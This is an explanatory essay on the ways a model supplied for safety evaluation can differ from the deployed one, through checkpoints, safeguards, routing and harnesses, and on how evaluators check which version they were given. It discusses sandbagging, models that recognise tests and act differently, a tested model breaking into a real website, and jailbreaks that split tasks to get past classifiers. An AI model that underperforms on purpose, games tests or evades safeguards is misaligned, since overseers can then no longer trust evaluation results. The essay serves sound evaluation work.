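# Altered Models in AI Safety Evaluations: How Evaluators Can Tell What They Were Given

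## Why the tested model and the deployed model can differ

Safety evaluations test what an AI model can do and how it behaves, mostly in areas where it could cause serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers run many of these tests themselves and also invite outside organisations to run them. An outside evaluator has to work with the supplied version, which is the model, settings and safeguards that the developer hands over for testing, usually through an interface the developer controls. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Customers and the developer's own staff use the deployed version. The two versions can differ, sometimes for good reasons, and an evaluator who sees only one of them may have no way to tell whether they do.

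### Llama 4 Maverick

A well-documented example, with commercial stakes, comes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena), a website that ranks language models by popularity. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model, and developers like to advertise high ratings. On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the learned numbers that make up the model and run it. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an LMArena score of 1417.

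The score of 1417 belonged to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. The announcement's text did not explain how this version differed from the released files. The leaderboard label, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was accurate but incomplete. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from the German news site heise online, points out that Meta gave no notice that the result did not belong to the freely available model. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many users assumed it was the public release.

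People discovered the difference by using the downloaded model, which lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects' *Llama 4*, noted that the difference persisted even when people ran the public model with Meta's recommended system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message). He found the explanation in Meta's own blog post, which said that the leaderboard version was a different model. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the mixed reports of quality to hosting services that had not yet stabilised their implementations. That may well explain why the public model did better on some hosts than on others, but it can't explain why it differed from the leaderboard version.

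LMArena responded within days in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. The site released more than 2,000 head-to-head results for public review, promised to add the public version, and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". In those results, the experimental model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. It dropped from second to fifth when LMArena turned on "style control", which tries to separate content from length and formatting. The Decoder reported that the public version, once it had enough votes, ranked 32nd on 12 April.

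The thirty-place gap probably overstates the difference in ability, because scores on the site often lie close together. At that time, even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the released model 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time of release on a broader index of test results, so the public got a decent model, though not the one that earned the headline score.

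It is less clear whether Meta broke a rule. In March 2024, the research group then behind the site published a policy that reserved the public leaderboard for models that third parties could use, through open weights, an interface or a service (LMSYS, 2024). heise online is right that nothing specifically forbade testing a customised model. But on a plain reading of the policy, a chat variant that Meta never released should not have had a public rank, and if so, LMArena shares the blame for listing it. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later gave the harshest account. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me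 what to do*. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and had little reason to be kind to Meta, but his statement is the closest thing to an admission on record.

Maverick was also one entry among many. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, plus 16 on the site's vision leaderboard. They warned that nothing guaranteed a match between the version on the leaderboard and the one the public could reach. Their main complaint was about selection. If a developer submits N variants and publishes only the best rating, the published number is

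$$\hat{\beta}_{\text{best}} = \max\{\hat{\beta}_1, \dots, \hat{\beta}_N\},$$

and for any N of two or more its expected value is higher than that of a single submission, because each rating carries some luck and the developer keeps the luckiest. If the errors follow a normal curve, the best of 27 identical entries will sit on average about two standard deviations above the true rating. To show the effect on the live site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

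Arena replied that the margins of error on those two scores overlap. They do, but a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. Arena's other points are stronger. The large gains in the paper's simulation depend on a spread that the researchers chose themselves. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for those gains, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. Neither party is neutral, since eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. An evaluator who runs a safety test once, before release, gets no comparable new data to correct a lucky score.

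Arena has since tightened its rules. A developer who wants a score at launch must now confirm in writing that the pre-release model is identical to the one it intends to release, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* provides for removal from the leaderboard if the two differ. Another version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, also lets the developer of a public model choose its system prompt. Arena can therefore test the same model that the public uses, but with instructions that users elsewhere don't have.

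### What an evaluator receives

"The model" is really a bundle of parts, and any of them can differ between test and deployment.

An evaluator either has a copy of the model's weights or sends it questions through an interface to the developer's servers. With Maverick, the difference was easy to detect because the weights were public, so outsiders could run the released model and see that it behaved differently from the tested one. An evaluator who tests an unreleased model through an interface usually has nothing to compare it with.

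The weights can also differ, because developers often keep training a model after giving evaluators a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but that a model can change so much in that time that the evaluator's version no longer resembles the one the developer deploys.

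The tested and deployed models can also differ in their instructions and safeguards. A model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it doesn't know the answer, its system prompt restricts it, it was trained to refuse, or a classifier stopped it. A classifier is a separate program that blocks requests or answers it classifies as harmful. An evaluator who wants to know what the model could do without these restrictions may ask the developer to turn off the classifiers or provide a helpful-only version, which is trained or altered not to refuse harmful requests.

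The last source of difference is the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Small choices in the testing software can change results substantially. After the Llama 4 release, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis changed its grading to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". The models stayed the same, but the score of Scout, which is smaller than Maverick, rose from 36 to 43 on the firm's index, while Maverick's rose from 49 to 50, according to The Decoder.

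An evaluator's level of access determines how much of this they can inspect. With black-box access, the evaluator can ask questions but see only outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). White-box access lets the evaluator see and modify the weights. From outputs alone, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model can't answer a question or is withholding the answer. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access helps distinguish these cases, partly because further training on chosen examples can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Deeper access also raises the risk that trade secrets or the weights themselves leak, so developers limit it.

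Deeper access does not settle which model the evaluator has, though. Someone with every weight of the wrong checkpoint still has the wrong checkpoint.

### Three assumptions behind a safety conclusion

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives no real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the developer releases it partly on that basis. The conclusion that the release is safe in this respect needs three assumptions:

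1. The supplied version is the one the developer claims it is.
2. The supplied version showed what it can do.
3. The result carries over to the deployed version.

Evaluators mostly trust the developer about which model they are testing. They get text and a model name through an interface, and the name is whatever the developer's server returns.

How much of its ability a model shows in testing depends partly on how thoroughly the evaluator can test it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the model Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but ended up with four days. Recent models also often recognise a test, which may affect what they show. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*,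 Anthropic's automated audits judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The judgement was made by another model from internal readouts, and cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The 43% figure is therefore not a measure of hidden ability, but it does mean that an evaluator can't simply assume the model would have acted the same way unobserved.

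Test results are hard to apply to a deployed model even when everyone is honest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to conclude much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Deployment also starts before release, and even a flawless test of the final checkpoint would miss two kinds of risk described in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer's own staff use a model internally, often long before the public sees it, and that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

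A reassuring result depends on these assumptions much more than an alarming one does. If the supplied version completes a dangerous task, evaluators don't need to assume it was performing at its best. The developer's incentive also differs from the one in the Maverick case, because a developer gains on a leaderboard from a version that looks more capable than the product, but gains in a test for dangerous capabilities from one that looks less capable or better behaved. The Maverick case shows how easily the tested and deployed models can differ, but it is weak evidence about how often developers create such differences in safety tests.

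### Four ways the assumptions fail

A developer may supply a declared variant, a version that the evaluator knows differs from the deployed one. For example, an evaluator may test a helpful-only version with the classifiers off to learn what a user could extract after getting past the safeguards. This is honest, but the result applies to the deployed model only once someone has worked out what the safeguards change.

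Undeclared accidental differences come from mistakes, which the evaluator can make as easily as the developer. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an evaluation of an OpenAI model with the testing firm Irregular. The model's instructions ruled out internet access, but the test environment had it, and the model broke into a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. The column raises the question of whether an evaluator who discovers such a fault months later could identify the runs it affected. Without a record of versions and configurations, the evaluator probably could not.

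People worry most about deliberate alteration by the developer. A developer could, for instance, train a copy of its model to answer questions about dangerous pathogens incorrectly, give that copy to the evaluator as the release candidate, and deploy the original. The claim about identity would then be false, and the other two assumptions would fail as a result.

Finally, the model itself may deliberately underperform. This is usually called sandbagging, whether the developer trained the model to do it or the model does it unprompted. For example, a model might infer that a high score on a hacking test would delay its release, and give wrong answers where it could have given correct ones. The evaluator would then get the wrong result even with the right weights.

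It seems fairest to place Maverick between a declared variant and a deliberate alteration, because Meta did declare a variant, in half a sentence and a label, but left out what readers most needed to know. Intent is hard to infer from a model's answers, so a method that catches an accidental swap will often catch a deliberate one without showing which it was. Underperformance by the model needs separate treatment, since checking that the right model ran doesn't show whether it performed below its ability.

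There are five main views on what to do:

- Disclosure rules would oblige developers to state in writing which version they supplied and how it differs from the deployed one.
- Output comparison has the evaluator send the same prompts to the supplied and deployed versions and test statistically whether one model could have produced both sets of answers.
- Hidden test questions look like ordinary use, or have answers the evaluator already knows, so that a developer can't tell which replies to doctor without risking discovery.
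- Technical proof relies on cryptography or secure processors to show which model and software produced an answer, so that the evaluator need not take the developer's word for it.
- Evaluators inside the company would work with something close to an employee's access, which the nonprofit METR has started to receive at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and which OpenAI has begun to offer in part to four organisations, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

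## The versions evaluators receive and which one should be tested

Honest developers change their models constantly, and all five views have to account for this. Evaluators who treated every change as suspicious would make many false accusations, but ignoring changes would mean missing some that invalidate the test.

Besides the weights, system prompt, safeguards and harness, a developer can change the numerical precision, the reasoning budget and how requests are routed between models. Some of these changes barely affect a result, and others move it by tens of percentage points.

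### Checkpoints, fine-tuning and precision

Evaluators often get an early checkpoint because the final weights don't exist yet. This is one reason some evaluators want to test during training. Early checkpoints are usually weaker than the final model, so a reassuring result may no longer hold by release. Evaluators won't see anything odd in the model's answers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that the earlier checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.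 AISI then received a newer checkpoint, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this one finished in 6 of 10. AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can "meaningfully change our estimates of frontier capabilities".

That is probably true, but these twenty runs can't show it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap this large if the two checkpoints were equally good. Nine of the twenty runs succeeded. If the checkpoint made no difference, those nine successes would have fallen on the two groups of ten at random, and the probability that exactly *k* of them fell on the older checkpoint would be

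$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}}{\binom{20}{9}}.$$

For *k* = 3 this is 25,200/167,960, or 0.150. Adding the more lopsided outcomes (*k* = 2, 1 and 0) brings the total to 0.185. Including the mirror-image outcomes, where the older checkpoint does better, doubles it to p ≈ 0.37. Two equally good checkpoints would therefore produce a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time. With the older checkpoint at 3 of 10, the newer one would have needed 9 successes to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05, since 8 gives 0.07. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint, at up to 100 million tokens a run.

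That result doesn't rule out a difference, and other evidence suggests there is one. The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the older one never did. (If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts, p is about 0.21.) Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. The older checkpoint scored very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the newer one was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The two checkpoints weren't run on all the same benchmarks, but the index is much better evidence than ten runs on one network.

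Epoch AI also reports that the stronger version is the one Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. If so, AISI's April results understated the capabilities of the model those partners already had. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to mislead, and AISI disclosed the newer checkpoint in May. But some people who argued that the model was no better than GPT-5.5 relied on scores from the earlier version.

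Developers also fine-tune models late in development to fix a fault, teach the model to use a new tool or suit a particular customer. Fine-tuning can change how a model handles one subject while leaving nearly everything else the same. A developer who wanted a model to look less capable could exploit this, and an evaluator would notice only by asking about the affected subject and comparing the answers with a baseline.

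Training on chosen tasks can raise a score too. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, and Anthropic reproduced the findings in its *System Card* (2026), the report a developer publishes about a model's testing. According to the card, the model did markedly better than Anthropic's earlier public models in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the training for similar tasks, but could not see what caused the high score.

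Versions of a model can also differ in numerical precision. Storing each weight with fewer digits makes a model cheaper and faster to run. Mild rounding usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but heavy rounding can reduce it more, especially on long tasks where small errors accumulate. A test at full precision may therefore overstate the capabilities of the rounded copy that customers use, while a test of the rounded copy may understate what the developer's own staff can use. Rounding would slightly change the wording the evaluator sees and perhaps the score, but both can also vary when the same model answers the same question twice.

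### Refusals, prompts, classifiers and routing

Anthropic offers the same model weights under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has extra safeguards against risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is for vetted people and organisations and relaxes some of those safeguards. Because the weights are identical, any real difference between the two must come from outside the weights.

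Some of a model's restraint is in its weights, as trained refusals that a helpful-only version lacks. Conversely, a supplied version that refuses more often than the deployed one would mislead evaluators by making the product look safer than it is. Evaluators can usually recognise a refusal, but some refusals are only partial. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes declined the explicit request and then gave related practical detail, so graders have to read the whole answer.

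A system prompt can have some of the same effect without any training. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages, with its classifiers off. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt, the model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time. With a near-final version of the claude.ai website's system prompt, the rate rose to 99.53%, so harmful responses fell from about 1 in 19 to about 1 in 213. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse than Claude Opus 5, which scored 96.34%, but with the website prompts it did better than Opus 5, which scored 98.54%.

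Developers have good reasons to write a different prompt for each product. But companies that build on the programming interface write their own prompts, so the website result doesn't apply to them. An evaluator also can't directly see a prompt that the developer's server adds before passing a question to the model.

Classifiers are separate from the model, so a developer can update them without retraining it. For cybersecurity, Anthropic first runs a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, on all traffic. A separate language model then examines the traffic the probe flags and helps decide whether to block it. A developer could mislead an evaluator by running stricter classifiers during the test than after it. If a classifier stops the conversation, the evaluator at least knows that something intervened.

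Routing is harder to notice, because a request that triggers a classifier may still get a fluent answer from a different model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes this arrangement in the earlier Fable 5, which hands certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Other developers route easy questions to small models to save money. An evaluator who doesn't know about the switch will measure the weaker model and attribute the result to the stronger one.

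Anthropic avoids this mistake in its cyber tests. It says that Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across those tests, so Fable performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. The system card therefore omits Fable's cyber scores and reports those of Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off.

Even occasional routing to another model can make a comparison inconclusive. On Toolathlon, a test of 108 office and web tasks, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 77.8% of 324 trials, behind Opus 5 at 80.6%. But Anthropic ran Fable with its classifiers on and Opus 5 with them off. Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work in 11 of Fable's trials, and the classifiers ended another four, which counted as failures. Fable could have scored as much as 82.4% if all 15 would otherwise have succeeded, so these results don't show which model is better at the tasks.

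Routing affects behaviour as well as capability. When Anthropic ran its automated behaviour audit on Fable 5.1 with all the classifiers and fallbacks on, it found minor regressions on several measures because the replacement models were less well aligned. Users would encounter these regressions, but a test of Fable's weights alone would have missed them.

### Reasoning budgets and harnesses

The reasoning budget is the number of tokens a model may spend on a problem. Developers and evaluators both limit it because tokens cost money, and evaluators also do so to keep results comparable. AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. Without the cap, it solved the sixth every time too. A developer that gave evaluators a smaller budget than customers would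 make its model look weaker, and the evaluator might notice only that the answers were quicker and shorter.

More reasoning doesn't always raise the score. On FrontierCode, a programming test that fails any edit outside the assigned task, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. At higher settings it sometimes added small, unrequested changes, according to Anthropic. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's best performance therefore has to try several effort settings.

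The largest effects in this section come from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives headline scores of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. These are the best scores on each harness, and they come from different reasoning settings:

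| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score rises by 45 points between low and maximum reasoning effort on the Standard harness, but hardly changes on the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who tested only one harness would draw the wrong conclusion about how much reasoning helps Astra, so evaluators can't safely measure each layer separately and add up the effects.

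OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and recommends that evaluators use them too. It has an interest in higher scores, but I don't think that makes its argument wrong, because a harness that discards a model's reasoning will underestimate what customers can do with the model.

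ARC Prize reasonably argues that only a common, minimal harness allows fair comparisons between developers. It now publishes both results with labels, but people often omit the labels when they repeat the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits making the same comparison in its launch coverage. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still impressive.

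In a test for dangerous capabilities, a poor harness makes a model look safer than it is, and a permissive one can make it look more dangerous by letting it cheat. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, report that in at least 4.8% of logs from one internal cyber test, the model succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. They recommend that each benchmark set standard rules for what an agent may use. Evaluators often run the harness themselves and know what is in it, so they can follow this advice more easily than most.

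### Which version to test

The dispute over which version to test is mostly about safeguards. One side wants a helpful-only version with the classifiers off, because dangerous-capability tests are meant to estimate the most a model can do. The other side wants the deployed version, because that is the one people use.

One reason to remove safeguards for testing is that they can fail. Someone may find a jailbreak (a way of phrasing or splitting requests that gets past the safeguards), steal the weights, or work at the company and have access to a less restricted version. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators limited to the commercial product can't test it reliably, because its safeguards can hide the most it can do. The cyber results for Mythos 5.1 support this argument. In Anthropic's test with known weaknesses in the Firefox browser, the model built a full working exploit in 245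 of 250 trials. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5.1 would have been measuring Opus 4.8 much of the time, and would have learned little about what vetted customers will be able to do with Mythos.

Safeguards also change more easily than weights. Any user can use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, a use Anthropic restricted more tightly in Fable 5. A policy decision may therefore make a test of the deployed version out of date, even if the weights stay the same.

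The main doubt about testing a helpful-only version is whether it has the same abilities as the ordinary model. Turning off an external classifier doesn't change the weights, but removing trained refusals usually does, because the developer either skips part of the training or trains the model again. Either could affect more than refusals. Anthropic's biology tests give some reason for concern. The ordinary model refused too often for the red-team exercises, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, so Anthropic mostly used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. That snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic also noted that some faults the experts found, such as overconfident plans and guessed figures, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version.

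Anthropic believes that none of this significantly affects its conclusions. That may be right, but the system card doesn't report a measurement of the effect. A helpful-only score estimates the most a model can do, so if removing refusals damaged the model, the score could be too low and make the model look safer than it is. Evaluators could partly check for this by giving both versions ordinary chemistry and programming tasks that neither would refuse. If the scores matched, general damage from removing refusals would be unlikely, but there could still be damage confined to the dangerous subjects that the evaluation is meant to test.

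Another objection to sharing helpful-only versions is that a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think that technical, legal and physical controls can reduce it. Evaluators don't need access to the weights, since they can query a helpful-only version through an interface. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice, so it doesn't settle whether evaluators should get a helpful-only version.

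The argument for testing the deployed version is that its safeguards are part of what the developer is releasing, and someone has to find out whether they work. A helpful-only test can't do this, because that version lacks the safeguards. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, each aimed at reproducing an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability. The testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In ten sessions they split the task into requests that looked harmless on their own, and four of those sessions produced an exploit, but only with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anyone deciding whether to release Fable needs to know how well its safeguards hold up, and the 245 successes in the Firefox test don't measure that.

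However, a good result for the deployed version depends on how hard the testers tried. Seventy-four hours is very little compared with the time the public will spend on a popular model. The result also doesn't cover what vetted customers, staff or thieves could do with the model.

The term "the deployed version" is ambiguous. Fable 5.1 has one system prompt on the website and whatever prompt the customer writes on the programming interface. In the system card, Anthropic tested "Fable 5.1" without classifiers on harmful requests, but with classifiers and a fallback model on many capability tests. The card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "no safeguards" and in another as having more permissive ones, while the audit of fallback behaviour ran it with every classifier except those for cybersecurity. Anthropic explains most of these choices where they arise, and few developers offer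 as much detail, but a reader who sees only the product name can't tell which configuration Anthropic tested.

Testing what users get can also raise or lower a model's scores, depending on the layer. Using a harness like the product's raised OpenAI's scores, because the products preserve the model's reasoning, but keeping the product's safeguards lowers scores on dangerous tasks. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should therefore use a harness at least as good as the product's and remove the safeguards.

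### Testing both and reporting the difference

The two sides are asking different questions, so the natural proposal is to test both versions and publish the difference in results. Developers already do part of this. OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, and Anthropic reports that its outside evaluators may get versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

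Fable and Mythos show what the comparison can look like. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks in science and engineering, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The weights are the same, so the obvious explanation for the gap is that Fable's safeguards sometimes interrupted legitimate work. But each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, and the error of a difference is larger than that of either score:

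$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{Mythos}}^2 + SE_{\text{Fable}}^2}.$$

This gives a standard error of between 2.3 and 2.8 points, so the gap of 5.1 points is about two standard errors, which is only suggestive. Comparing the versions task by task would probably be more precise, since both attempted the same 66 tasks.

A difference in results is also easy to interpret only if the two versions differ in only one way. Fable and Mythos come close to this. The helpful-only model in Anthropic's biology tests was an earlier snapshot and also lacked refusals, so a gap between it and Fable could reflect later training, the refusals or the classifiers. A cleaner design would use three versions: the full product, the same weights with the classifiers off, and a helpful-only version made by the developer from those weights. An evaluator could then see roughly what each safeguard contributes.

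For misuse, the average difference can also understate the risk. Suppose a model completes 90% of dangerous tasks without safeguards and 2% with them. If the 2% comes from a jailbreak that anyone can copy, an attacker may be able to repeat it on demand. Testing the deployed version therefore requires both rerunning the same benchmark and having people actively try to defeat the safeguards, as Trajectory Labs did.

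The main practical objection to testing both versions is that it leaves time for fewer runs of each, and the AISI example shows how little ten runs can establish. Testing the helpful-only version first can help. If thorough testing shows that it can't do the dangerous task, the evaluator can spend less time on whether the safeguards would have stopped it. If it can do the task, most of the remaining effort should go into attacking the deployed version. I think this is the best use of a short evaluation, provided that the helpful-only version is a faithful copy of the original, though the evaluator usually has to take the developer's word for that.

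## Relying on the developer's disclosures

Evaluators who have to rely on the developer's claims can at least ask for them in writing. A written assurance is a signed or recorded statement about the supplied version, for example that it is the checkpoint the developer plans to release, or that nobody trained it to do badly on dangerous tasks. It proves nothing by itself, but the case for it is that it takes little effort, covers facts that no outside test can check, and makes lying riskier.

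### Why ask for a statement

Answering a page of questions takes a few employees a few hours and exposes no weights. Deeper access is harder to arrange, and Charnock and colleagues point out that some companies may have nobody experienced in running the security controls it needs.

The more important advantage is that the developer can disclose facts that an evaluator can't learn from the model's outputs alone. Suppose a model does poorly on an evaluator's hacking tasks. Somebody at the company knows whether the developer trained the model to fail them, whether the developer's own team got far better results with a private harness, and whether the developer plans another two weeks of training before release.

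A required statement also leaves less room for ambiguity. If Meta had needed to confirm in writing that the leaderboard version of Maverick was the public one, it would have had to explain the difference or lie. A lie is easier to punish than an omission. The requirement would also help honest developers, because someone would have to look up which checkpoint the server was running before signing and might find a mistake.

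The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body of the leading AI companies, agrees that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims about safety-critical capabilities and safeguards. But evaluators can only confirm a claim if the developer has made it precise enough to check.

### METR's assurance checklist

METR tried relying on OpenAI's disclosures when it evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a new "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that its results weren't misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

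The second method depends partly on the first. A model's reasoning is good evidence about its intentions only if the developer hasn't trained it to write innocent-looking reasoning, and an outsider can't easily tell whether that happened.

The progress report doesn't list the questions, but METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers for a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated |
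|---|---|
| Training gave the model no reason to hide information or mislead METR | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities or directly train the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering | The measured capabilities fitted the growth in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
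| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight of its security-critical functions |
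| METR's assumptions for its forecast were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them, and its conclusion depended heavily on them. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and projected that OpenAI's models would reach at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered a time horizon below 20 hours too short for a model to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying.

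That leaves a margin of about 1.5 times. If the projection scales in proportion to its starting point, the true horizon that would have brought it to the limit is

$$2.7 \text{ hours} \times \frac{20}{13.4} \approx 4.0 \text{ hours}.$$

A developer who had trained a model with a four-hour time horizon to perform like one with a 2.7-hour horizon could have turned a borderline result into a reassuring one. The trend would not have revealed this, because the lower figure was in line with GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this. METR found no sign of sandbagging in the model's reasoning, and the result matched its general impression of the model and other benchmark scores. But OpenAI had supplied those scores, and METR called its own evidence on sandbagging weak.

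The wording of the assurances also matters. OpenAI's statement that it had not suppressed relevant capabilities is fairly blunt, and would be hard to defend if it were false. Other assurances could be true and still mislead. A developer with an internal tool that raised scores by a fifth could truthfully say that it had shared everything known to improve performance "drastically", and one that had avoided running a test that might give unwelcome results could truthfully say that it knew of no contradictory evidence.

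METR also doesn't say in its summary that the version OpenAI supplied was the one it would release, although OpenAI gave METR more detail than METR published. One of the assurances, as METR summarises it, is about the reasoning of "GPT-5", but the model under test was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This is probably loose drafting, but it would matter in a dispute over what OpenAI had promised.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the right to block conclusions

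By June 2026, OpenAI was sharing more. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, the "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (its unedited written reasoning), a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR had first used the questionnaire for its Frontier Risk Report, a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

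The word "final" answers a question that the earlier summary left open, at least if OpenAI made no changes afterwards. "Railfree" is less helpful because METR's post does not define it, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI switched off the classifiers, removed the trained refusals or did both.

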